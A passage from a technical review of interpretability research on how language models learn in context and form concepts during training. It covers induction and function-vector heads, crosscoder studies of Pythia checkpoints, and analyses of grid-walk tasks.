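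The researchers also ablated individual heads in the small models more than 50,000 times. In models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning score from the start of the sudden change to the end of training. Ablating induction heads also reduced the score in small models with MLPs, but the size of that effect is harder to interpret because in-context learning may also depend on interactions between heads and MLPs.

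The researchers ran no ablations on the full-scale models, so the evidence for those models came from timing and a few striking examples. In one example, a head in the 13-billion-parameter model processed lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines with the same combination of categories, and the same head also copied random sequences.

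Olsson and colleagues called their evidence for large models indirect. With 15 checkpoints, two changes can easily seem simultaneous when they are not. Both changes might also share a cause, such as the model learning to combine heads from different layers, which would allow many mechanisms besides induction. The score is also a problem, because it is about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. The large model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, so the subtraction removes it. A constant score after the jump could likewise hide later changes in how the model learns from its context.

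### Heads that carry the task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) searched for the attention heads that models use to perform few-shot tasks, without assuming how those heads work. Many of the tasks cannot be solved by copying.

They first gave a model prompts that demonstrate a task, such as producing antonyms, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Next they shuffled the answers, so that "hot" came with "slow", "fast" with "tall" and "short" with "cold", and the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts, and measured the change in the probability of the right answer:

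$$P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a_t) - P(y \mid \tilde p).$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer, $a$ is the head's output and $\bar a_t$ is its average for task $t$. If the probability of $y$ rises from 0.05 to 0.20, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt. The heads with the highest average scores across tasks are the *function-vector heads*. The sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's *function vector*.

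In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the researchers used just 10 of the 448 heads. Across six tasks, adding the function vector about a third of the way through the layers raised accuracy on shuffled prompts from 39.1% to 90.8%. With no examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2. These figures cover only questions the model answered correctly when given ten intact examples, so they measure how much of that ability the vector reproduces.

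The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given a sentence beginning "When I think of the word", GPT-J gave the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it. Adding a function vector in the late layers had little effect, so it seems that the vector specifies the task and later layers carry it out.

Earlier layers prepare the information that these heads collect. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, blocked information from passing between chosen parts of the prompt in the fully trained Gemma-2 2B. In one test, each example could pass information only from its input to its output, and from there to the end of the prompt. The model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks, but less than 60% on capitalizing words and naming capital cities. When examples could also receive information from earlier ones, the model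 recovered at least 90% of its accuracy on all five tasks with ten examples. The model therefore uses earlier examples to help interpret later ones.

### Function-vector heads against induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5–15%. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score. Ablating the strongest induction heads can therefore remove some function-vector heads too, which can lead researchers to attribute the effect of those heads to copying.

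To separate the effects, they ran each ablation in two versions. In the first, they replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads, between 1% and 20% of the total, with averages. In the second, they did the same but left the top 2% of heads of the other kind intact. They identified function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured accuracy on 19 different ones.

In the first version, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, but less than removing function-vector heads. In the second version, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy only about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally in the smallest model, but the larger the model, the more function-vector heads mattered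 relative to induction heads.

The token-loss difference gave a different ranking: in models with more than 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Olsson and colleagues had chosen this measure because it is more general than few-shot accuracy and does not depend on which tasks are chosen. As long as researchers treated the two measures as interchangeable, evidence that induction heads reduce the loss on late tokens also looked like evidence that they drive few-shot learning. In the smallest models, neither ablation changed the token-loss difference more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues found large effects in theirs. This discrepancy is unresolved, but the two studies used different models and chose the heads differently.

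Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, after about 34 billion. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

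Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model learns induction first because it is simpler, and that this helps it learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. The heads may instead perform both induction and the function-vector mechanism, with their induction scores falling because they divide their attention among more uses. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, since function-vector heads with low induction scores matter a great deal for accuracy. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so a function-vector head does not have to start as an induction head. Checkpoints alone also cannot show whether the model as a whole needs induction heads before it can form function-vector heads.

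### Training a model not to copy

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by removing most of the benefit of copying during training. They trained models with a billion weights for 19,900 steps, using Pythia's text collection and settings. Their method, Hapax, ignores the loss on any token that completes a pair already seen in the context. If "Mira Voss" appears twice, the second "Voss" does not count towards the loss. This excluded 31.7% of tokens, a rough indication of how often copying could help in ordinary text.

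Two more direct approaches had failed. When the researchers penalized the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by reading information from a neighbouring position. When they reset strong induction heads to random weights in a smaller model, that model formed about three times as many induction heads as usual.

Hapax suppressed copying, but not completely. By the end of training, the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than that of an ordinary model. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. To test whether training on fewer tokens explained this, the researchers trained a control model that ignored the same number of tokens at random. At step 5,000, the control continued 93.5% of random sequences correctly, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for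 the Hapax model.

The researchers then tested the models on 34 tasks whose answers are not copies of the input, with five examples per prompt. In a second version of the test, none of the examples had the same answer as the question.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Hapax | Ordinary, answer excluded | Hapax, answer excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalization | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
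| Word forms, synonyms and antonyms | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Facts and sequences | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation into English | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying or answering longer texts | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All tasks | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

The second version makes the Hapax model look better than it should on tasks with few possible answers. If a text can only be positive or negative, excluding the right label leaves five examples that all have the wrong one, and a model that tends to copy will repeat it. The ordinary model's accuracy on sentiment fell from 64.6% to 2.7%. The word-form and translation scores are better evidence, because excluding the answer hardly changed them. The Hapax model did better on both, putting 78.2% of verbs into the past tense correctly, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model. Two models with 2.8 billion weights gave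 a similar overall result on the standard test, with 25.2% for Hapax and 23.0% for ordinary training.

Function-vector heads still formed in the Hapax model, and removing them still reduced accuracy. Few-shot learning therefore does not require the sudden appearance of many strong induction heads. Weak copying might still help, since the Hapax model retained some. A stricter version of the method also ignored near-matches, such as the same word with and without a leading space, which excluded 52.5% of the tokens. Average accuracy on the standard test fell to 10.9%, but this may be because it also discarded much useful training data.

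In two more pairs of training runs, the ordinary and Hapax models both scored below 3% on the answer-excluded tests until about step 3,000, then improved together. Yin and Steinhardt had found that few-shot accuracy began to rise much earlier, at about the time induction heads appear. Part of that early rise may come from prompts that contain the answer.

The experiment also showed that the sudden change in the token-loss difference reported in 2022 was real, but mostly a change in copying. The measure jumped early in ordinary training but got worse in the Hapax model, even as that model learned the few-shot tasks. When the researchers recalculated it using only positions where copying could not predict the next token, the ordinary model's jump disappeared and the two models performed about equally.

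### Memorization or a general rule

Even copying might depend on what a model has memorized. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Illusion or Algorithm?* by giving Pythia checkpoints sequences of random tokens, which were almost certainly absent from the training text and so could not have been memorized. When a sequence contained ten random tokens followed by an eleventh, and later repeated those ten, fully trained models with at least 410 million weights supplied the eleventh 98.6–99.9% of the time.

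The models were less accurate with rare tokens, however. Niu and colleagues estimated how common a token is from its position in the vocabulary, since the program that builds the vocabulary generally adds common tokens first. In the largest model, with 12 billion weights, the correlation between position and accuracy was −0.76. Copying began to work for common tokens at about step 1,000 and spread to rarer ones over the next few thousand steps. From about step 20,000, the gap in accuracy between common and rare tokens stayed roughly constant.

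Errors also increased when the researchers inserted ten random tokens shortly before the end of the pattern, and a different ten when it recurred. The largest model's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%, although the token just before the answer was the same both times. An induction head that matches only one token would have found the answer, so the model probably relies on longer matches as well.

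Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither memorization nor a symbolic algorithm, which would work equally well on any tokens. This fairly describes the models' behaviour, but the models could still have a general copying circuit that fails on rare tokens because they learned poor representations of those tokens during training.

Unlike copying, word translation showed no jump around step 1,000 and kept improving late into training. This fits the later, more gradual growth of function-vector heads.

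### Whether in-context learning fades in real pretraining

In Singh and colleagues' small networks, in-context learning faded as training continued. The clearest sign of something similar in a language model comes from Pythia-70M. Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports that the model's highest induction score falls from 0.93 at about 2 billion tokens to 0.36 at 67 billion, less than a quarter of the way through training. The finished model also copied poorly in Niu and colleagues' tests, completing only 2–7% of the random patterns. But random tokens are a severe test, and a small model could lose the ability to copy arbitrary sequences and still repeat names and phrases in ordinary text, where other clues also make them likely.

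Induction scores also decline in larger models, but the abilities mostly remain. Many heads in Şahin and colleagues' ordinary billion-weight model peaked early and then weakened. In their two additional runs, the token-loss difference peaked at 0.45 and then settled at about 0.42. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction scores levelled off or dipped in Pythia while few-shot accuracy kept rising. At the end of training, the Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights still completed 93–100% of gap-free random patterns.

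Pythia trained on about 300 billion tokens, so fading could still begin with longer training. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion, and Yin and Steinhardt measured induction scores in its 7-billion-parameter version similar to those in the other models. This makes a general loss of copying unlikely at that scale, but a finished model's score doesn't show whether it was once higher. The contrast with Singh and colleagues' networks probably comes from the data, since using context keeps improving a model's predictions on ordinary text.

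Howe points out that checkpoints usually come from a single run of each configuration, so researchers cannot separate the effects of the configuration from those of the seed. The decline in Pythia-70M might be typical of models that small, or peculiar to that run. All five series of Pythia checkpoints that Howe examined developed copying by about 2.1 billion tokens, but they had the same batch size and context length. They also have no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so smaller differences in timing would not show up. Şahin and colleagues' additional ordinary runs produced eight and nine heads with induction scores above 0.8, compared with 12 in the main run. Those runs also used different hardware and numerical precision, so the seed may not be the only reason for the difference.

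## Language models during pretraining: when concepts appear inside the model

To give the plural of a noun or name a country's capital, a model needs attention heads that encode the task, and it also has to represent the words involved. In the toy image experiments, researchers chose the concepts in advance and gave each one its own axis in a concept space. Ordinary text has no list of concepts, so researchers either use an algorithm to search for them or pick a few and test how well each checkpoint encodes them.

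### Splitting activations into features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The list is its *dictionary*, and each entry is a *feature*. The dictionary has more entries than the activations have dimensions, because models appear to fit in extra concepts by letting their directions overlap. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

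$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The number $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and column $d_i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. Training minimizes

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes the use of many features.

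Suppose each activation has two numbers and the dictionary contains the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. The activation $(3,4)$ is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of $7\lambda$. It is also 5 times the third direction, which gives a penalty of $5\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. Researchers then read the passages where that feature is strongest and try to name what the passages have in common.

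### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint makes it hard to follow a feature through training. Barez and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds often share fewer than half of their features. If a feature is missing from one checkpoint's autoencoder, the model may lack it, or the autoencoder may have learned a different set of features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) also warns that matching separately trained dictionaries is error-prone.

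A *crosscoder* avoids the matching step by learning one set of feature strengths for all the checkpoints together. It runs the same text through every checkpoint $c$ and computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W^{c}_{\text{enc}}\,x_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat x_c = W^{c}_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^{c}_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each feature has a separate direction $d_i^{c}$ for each checkpoint. If it does not help to reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, the penalty shrinks its direction there towards zero. The length of the direction therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present. For two checkpoints, the *relative decoder norm* is

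$$\frac{\|d_i^{(2)}\|}{\|d_i^{(1)}\| + \|d_i^{(2)}\|}.$$

It is near 0 for a feature that belongs to the earlier checkpoint and near 1 for one that belongs to the later checkpoint.

| Invented feature | Earlier direction | Later direction | Lengths | Relative norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.9, 1.2) | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Is new | (0, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 and 2 | 1 |
| Turns | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |

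In the last row, the feature is equally strong at both checkpoints, but the model encodes it in a perpendicular direction at the later one. The norm doesn't capture this change, nor does it show whether the model uses the feature for a given task.

### Grammatical features in three models

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for the features behind subject–verb agreement. They studied Pythia, OLMo (trained on 3 trillion tokens) and the multilingual BLOOM, each with about a billion weights. They used crosscoders with 16,384 features to compare checkpoints of each model, choosing checkpoints where accuracy or the middle layer's activations changed noticeably. In Pythia, accuracy rose from about 50% after 128 million tokens to over 90% after 4 billion, so they compared checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

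A typical test item begins "The octopi", and the model should prefer "have" to "has". To measure a feature's causal effect, the researchers take

$$m = \ln p(\text{wrong}) - \ln p(\text{correct})$$

and ask how much $m$ rises when they set the feature to zero. If the model gives "have" a probability of 0.3 and "has" 0.1, then $m = -1.10$. If both are 0.2 without the feature, $m = 0$ and the feature's effect is 1.10. To save computation, they estimated these effects from gradients. They then divided the size of a feature's effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints.

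| What the Pythia feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The most important features early in training were for particular word pieces, but later they were for grammatical classes. The checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens shared many of their most important features, but others were found mainly in one of the two. The model was therefore still changing how it handled agreement after its accuracy had levelled off.

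In BLOOM, some features specific to one language were replaced by features shared between languages. At 6 billion tokens, for example, one feature detected main verbs only in English. The ten most important features for each language overlapped more at 341 billion tokens than at 6 billion, especially among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, though overlap among these four dipped at 55 billion. Hindi shared few features with the other languages, and most of those detected punctuation or brackets.

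Bayazit and colleagues checked both measures by ablating the top features one at a time. On one agreement task in Pythia, between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, the ablation results had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the relative causal effect but only 0.32 with the relative decoder norm. A feature's presence can therefore be a poor guide to its importance, although the gap between the measures was usually much smaller, and the norm did slightly better in a few comparisons.

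### When features form

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features more closely in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, using 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features existed in the random starting weights. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, which is also when Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear in Pythia. Around this step, feature directions turned until they were nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions, and they continued to turn slowly afterwards.

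Most features that formed during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints come from that step or later. The pattern was much the same in two Pythia runs with other seeds and in a GPT-2 model. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) identifies features by when they fire instead of by their direction, and also finds that feature formation is concentrated early, with the rate of new features falling about 40-fold in roughly the first 1% of training.

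Simple features tended to appear before complex ones, but the relationship was weak. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and these ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when the features peaked, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation. The order was clearer for specific types of features. In Pythia-6.9B, features that depend on the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, while features for continuing repeated sequences mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction heads form much earlier than these repeated-sequence features, which may therefore reflect refinements of copying rather than its beginning.

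Ge and colleagues examined sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are" to connect features with behaviour. Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's performance. Keeping only the top features restored performance on subject-verb agreement, but not when the model had to work out which of two people receives something.

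They propose that training has two stages. In the *statistical learning phase*, the model learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and its loss approaches the lowest value those frequencies allow. In the *feature learning phase*, it builds sparse features that reduce the loss further. The first stage is consistent with Belrose and colleagues' finding that early Pythia checkpoints match simple token statistics. It is less certain that the model learns little else before step 1,000, because a crosscoder misses anything it can't express as sparse features.

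### What the dictionary adds

In the small example above, two different sets of features rebuilt $(3,4)$ exactly, and only the penalty distinguished them. The same ambiguity exists on a much larger scale in real activations. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend treating a dictionary as one valid approximate description, not as the model's true features. They add that common features with clear meanings tend to recur across seeds, while rare ones vary a lot.

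The choice of dictionary can distort a feature's history. In *feature absorption*, a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. For example, a feature for words starting with "s" fails to fire on "short" because "short" has its own feature. In a crosscoder, this could make a general concept seem to fade just as the model learns finer distinctions. Ge and colleagues found a related problem with three features for repeated text. Each appeared and vanished abruptly, in separate periods of training, but almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one of them. The concept persisted while the crosscoder represented it with different features at different times, and larger dictionaries split it into more features.

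They also checked whether the length of a feature's direction reflects its strength. For each feature, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict when the feature was active. The probe's error correlated with the direction's length at −0.87 on average. This supports using length as a measure of strength, but the labels came from the crosscoder, so the result cannot show that another dictionary would find the same features.

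The crosscoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, especially late in training. When Bayazit and colleagues replaced Pythia's middle-layer activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions, the loss rose by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at 286 billion. The early increase was smaller partly because the model still predicted poorly, so replacing its activations could do less harm, but the late features still leave out information the model uses. The broad timing of when features appear is therefore more reliable than the appearance or disappearance of any single feature, especially since it holds across seeds and dictionary sizes.

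### Testing concepts chosen in advance

Probes avoid some of these problems because researchers choose the concept and supply the labels. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained probes for 12 properties, such as part of speech and word frequency, at 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. They also measured *concept energy*, which is how strongly the loss depends on the directions the probe uses. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations and $U$ contains the $k$ directions for a concept, the share of the gradient in those directions is

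$$\pi = \frac{\sum \|U^{\top} g\|^2}{\sum \|g\|^2}.$$

In a space of $d$ dimensions, $k$ random directions would capture a share $k/d$ of the gradient on average. Let $\pi$ be the share captured by the probe's $k$ directions. Concept energy is $\log_2\frac{\pi}{k/d}$ minus the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels. For example, if one direction in a 1,024-dimensional space captures 1/128 of the gradient, its share is eight times the random value and the logarithm is 3. If the random-label probe scores 1, the concept energy is 2.

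The first peak in concept energy came before the steepest rise in the probe's performance for 11 of 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 of 12 in the larger. This suggests that training acts on a concept before a probe can easily read it. But nearly half of the energy curves had more than one peak, and the order depends on which point on the curve is used. When the researchers used the point at which half of the total energy had accumulated, energy came first for only 4 of the 12 properties in each model.

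For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-410M, the probe improved fastest at about step 300, while the model's choice of verbs improved fastest at about step 1,400. Grammatical information may therefore start to form during what Ge and colleagues call the statistical phase. But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because the last word before the verb is enough to predict the verb's number 84.7% of the time, and the probe reached 93% accuracy only after about 1,000 steps.

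### How often two things must occur together

Facts allow a more direct link to the training data, because researchers can count how often the words for a fact appear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. A model goes from "France" to "Paris" through many nonlinear layers, but for some relations a single linear formula approximates the whole computation:

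$$o \approx W s + b.$$

Here $s$ is the subject's activation in a middle layer and $o$ is the final activation that produces the answer. The researchers estimated $W$ and $b$ from eight examples per relation. To test the formula, they used it to edit the subject's activation, for instance to change the model's answer for Miles Davis's instrument from trumpet to guitar. The share of edits that work is the relation's *causality* score.

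They then searched about 2 trillion tokens of OLMo's training data for sequences that contain both the subject and the object. The average number of these co-occurrences correlated with causality at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone. Causality averaged above 0.9 once a relation's pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. At the first checkpoint examined, 41 billion tokens into training, some relations had already passed the threshold and had high scores. Frequency therefore seems to matter more than how far training has progressed. Three models are too few to establish how the threshold depends on model size.

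A model can answer correctly without a linear formula. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the causality score was only 44%. These pairs had occurred together about 21 times on average. For foods and their countries, causality was higher than accuracy at one point in training, at 65% compared with 42%. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that frequency causes the linear encoding, because testing this would require training new models on altered data.

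They also trained a statistical model that uses a language model's probabilities and the quality of the linear formula to estimate how often an object appears in that model's training data. For relations it was not fitted on, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count about 70% of the time. When they fitted it on OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, which had different training data, the figure was 65%. Using only the language model's probabilities and accuracy gave 42%, and always guessing the average gave 31%.

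Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the method estimated 5,826 when the prompt asked for Prince William's mother and 131 when it asked for Prince Harry's. Estimates of how often a pair occurs together were little better than guessing the average. The method could give a rough idea of which subjects a closed data set covers, but it cannot show whether the data contained a particular fact.

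### Singular learning theory at a billion weights

Frequency counts and probes require researchers to decide what to look for, but the local learning coefficient does not. This measure, from singular learning theory, roughly counts the weights that a solution depends on. Researchers had already applied it and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but without an independently identified circuit to compare it with. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) compared the coefficient with such a circuit in Pythia-1B.

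They studied the task of closing nested brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the correct closing bracket is ")". Using ablations and patching, they identified 26 attention heads and MLPs that account for most of the model's performance on this task. They then measured how sharply the model's predictions change when the weights of a single head or MLP change slightly, for all 144 of these parts at all 154 checkpoints. This sharpness, or *curvature*, is closely related to the learning coefficient. If curvature tracks a part's importance, it should change at the same time as the effect of ablating that part.

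Changes in a part's curvature from one checkpoint to the next did track changes in its ablation effect, with a median correlation of 0.51. But the correlation was almost as high, at 0.50, when each part's curvature was compared with the typical ablation effect across the whole model. Curvature therefore mostly showed when the model was changing and gave little information about where. A count of tightly constrained directions, which is closer to the learning coefficient itself, was more specific to each part. Yet among the 26 parts of the bracket circuit, its correlation with changes in importance was only 0.09. As those parts became more important, they acted more strongly along directions that were already constrained, so the count barely changed.

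Ji and colleagues also found that the usual way of estimating the coefficient at this scale shifts each weight by several times its typical size, which changes the model's predictions. The estimate then reflects more than the region immediately around the trained weights, which makes earlier results from large models harder to interpret.

In the finished model, the rank correlation between a part's estimated coefficient and its ablation effect was 0.64 on the artificial brackets but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a sudden change before it happened.

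## Finished language models: whether context changes how concepts are represented

By the end of training, a language model has a representation for every common word. The representation of "apple" lies near that of "orange", and the representations of the days of the week form a ring. A prompt can give a word a new meaning. For example, if a user writes that a company has launched a product called Strawberry, the word now refers to the product. Researchers disagree about whether a model reorganizes its representations to fit such a prompt, and whether it uses the reorganized representations. Much of the dispute concerns one artificial task and one model, Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024 and which has 8 billion weights and 32 layers.

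### Random walks over a grid of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a word directly above, below or beside the current one. The prompt lists the words visited but doesn't show the grid. The model's task, called *in-context graph tracing*, is to continue the walk with a valid step.

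*Rule-following accuracy* is the total probability the model gives to the neighbours of the current word. If the neighbours of "apple" are "bird" and "house", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, its accuracy at that step is 0.8. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.19.

To see how the model represents the words, the researchers averaged each word's activations in a late layer over the last 50 tokens. They plotted the 16 averages along their first two principal components. With a long enough prompt, the words formed a recognizable copy of the grid. Another test arranged the words in a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6 but almost opposite each other in layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

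They measured the match with *Dirichlet energy*, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. It is also zero when all the vectors are identical, so later studies usually divide it by the same sum over all pairs of words.

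As the prompt grew, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure of the graph and then uses it to predict. They suggested that the model learns the structure by implicitly minimizing the energy. To support this, they proved that if a set of vectors minimizes the energy without collapsing, its first two principal components give a standard drawing of the graph. But any process that makes neighbours more similar lowers the energy, so the fall does not show which process is responsible or whether the model's predictions depend on it.

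They also considered whether the model might simply copy. If it needs to have seen the current word only once before, the chance that it can copy a valid step after $l$ words drawn at random from $n$ is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

For a ring of 50 words, a copier that is perfect after one sighting would reach 64% accuracy after 50 draws. The model's accuracy instead rose slowly at first and then more steeply, and a copier that needs two sightings did not fit either. These results don't rule out an induction circuit that becomes more confident with each repetition. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), which reuses the task, treats such curves only as a sign of when copying becomes possible.

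### Weekdays in a new order

Unrelated words have little prior structure for the prompt to override, so Park and colleagues ran a harder test with the days of the week. They shuffled the days, placed them on a new ring and showed the model pairs of neighbours from it. The first two principal components, which account for the most variation, still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth.

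The model still learned to predict neighbours on the new ring well when the prompt was long enough. Its answers therefore followed the new ring's order, even though a different order dominated its representations. This is the first sign that the most visible structure in the activations may be a poor guide to what the model uses.

### Copying as the explanation

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) argues that the model doesn't need a map of the grid. An induction circuit predicts words that followed the current word earlier in the context. Consecutive words in a random walk are always neighbours, so these predictions are always valid steps. After several different words have followed "apple", the circuit can divide the probability among them.

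Arditi reproduced the original result with walks of 1,400 words, then set the outputs of some of the model's 1,024 attention heads to zero.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Visible |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | About 0.40 | Still visible |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Lost |

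Removing four induction heads reduced accuracy to about 0.60, and removing two previous-token heads reduced it slightly further. Without the strongest induction heads, accuracy still rose as the prompt grew, but without the previous-token heads it levelled off.

The third row of the table is the most informative. Accuracy fell by more than half while the grid remained, so the model needs more than the grid in its activations to do the task well. The last row is consistent with both explanations, because removing previous-token heads also damages the induction circuit, which would lower accuracy even if the grid had no function.

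### How mixing neighbours produces a map

If the model does not use the grid, something else must explain why it appears. Arditi's answer is *neighbour mixing*. Previous-token heads add the preceding word, which is always a neighbour here, to the current word's vector, so a word's average over many visits contains something of all its neighbours:

$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)} e_j,$$

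where $e_i$ is the word's original vector and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours.

Suppose that four words form a ring and start as perpendicular vectors of length 1. The squared distance between any two of them is 2, so the vectors contain no trace of the ring. After mixing, the first two words become

$$\tilde e_1 = e_1 + \tfrac12(e_2+e_4), \qquad \tilde e_2 = e_2 + \tfrac12(e_1+e_3).$$

The difference between words 1 and 2, which are neighbours, is now $\tfrac12(e_1 - e_2 - e_3 + e_4)$, which has a squared length of 1. Words 1 and 3 are opposite each other and share the same two neighbours, so the added parts cancel. Their difference is still $e_1 - e_3$, and their squared distance stays at 2. One round of mixing has therefore moved four equally distant points into a square, with neighbours in the ring at distance 1 along the sides and opposite words at distance $\sqrt2$ along the diagonals.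 The Dirichlet energy, counting each pair in both directions, has fallen from 16 to 8, and its share of the total over all pairs has fallen from 2/3 to 1/2.

Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and one round of mixing produced a clear four-by-four grid. The model's own activations also showed signs of mixing. For example, when "math" came after "plane", the vector for "math" tended to lie between the average vectors for the two words.

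The weekday result may have the same cause. Mixing adds to a word's vector without erasing what was there, so strong existing structure could remain, along with a weaker trace of the new neighbours.

### Limits of the copying account

Arditi points out that a real attention head cannot add a complete copy of the previous word's vector, because it passes the vector through a matrix that keeps only some of its directions. The real model also has many heads and layers, while the toy calculation has a single step. Copying is sufficient for this task, so the result may not carry over to tasks that require more than copying, such as predicting sequences with hierarchical structure, which Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) study in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*.

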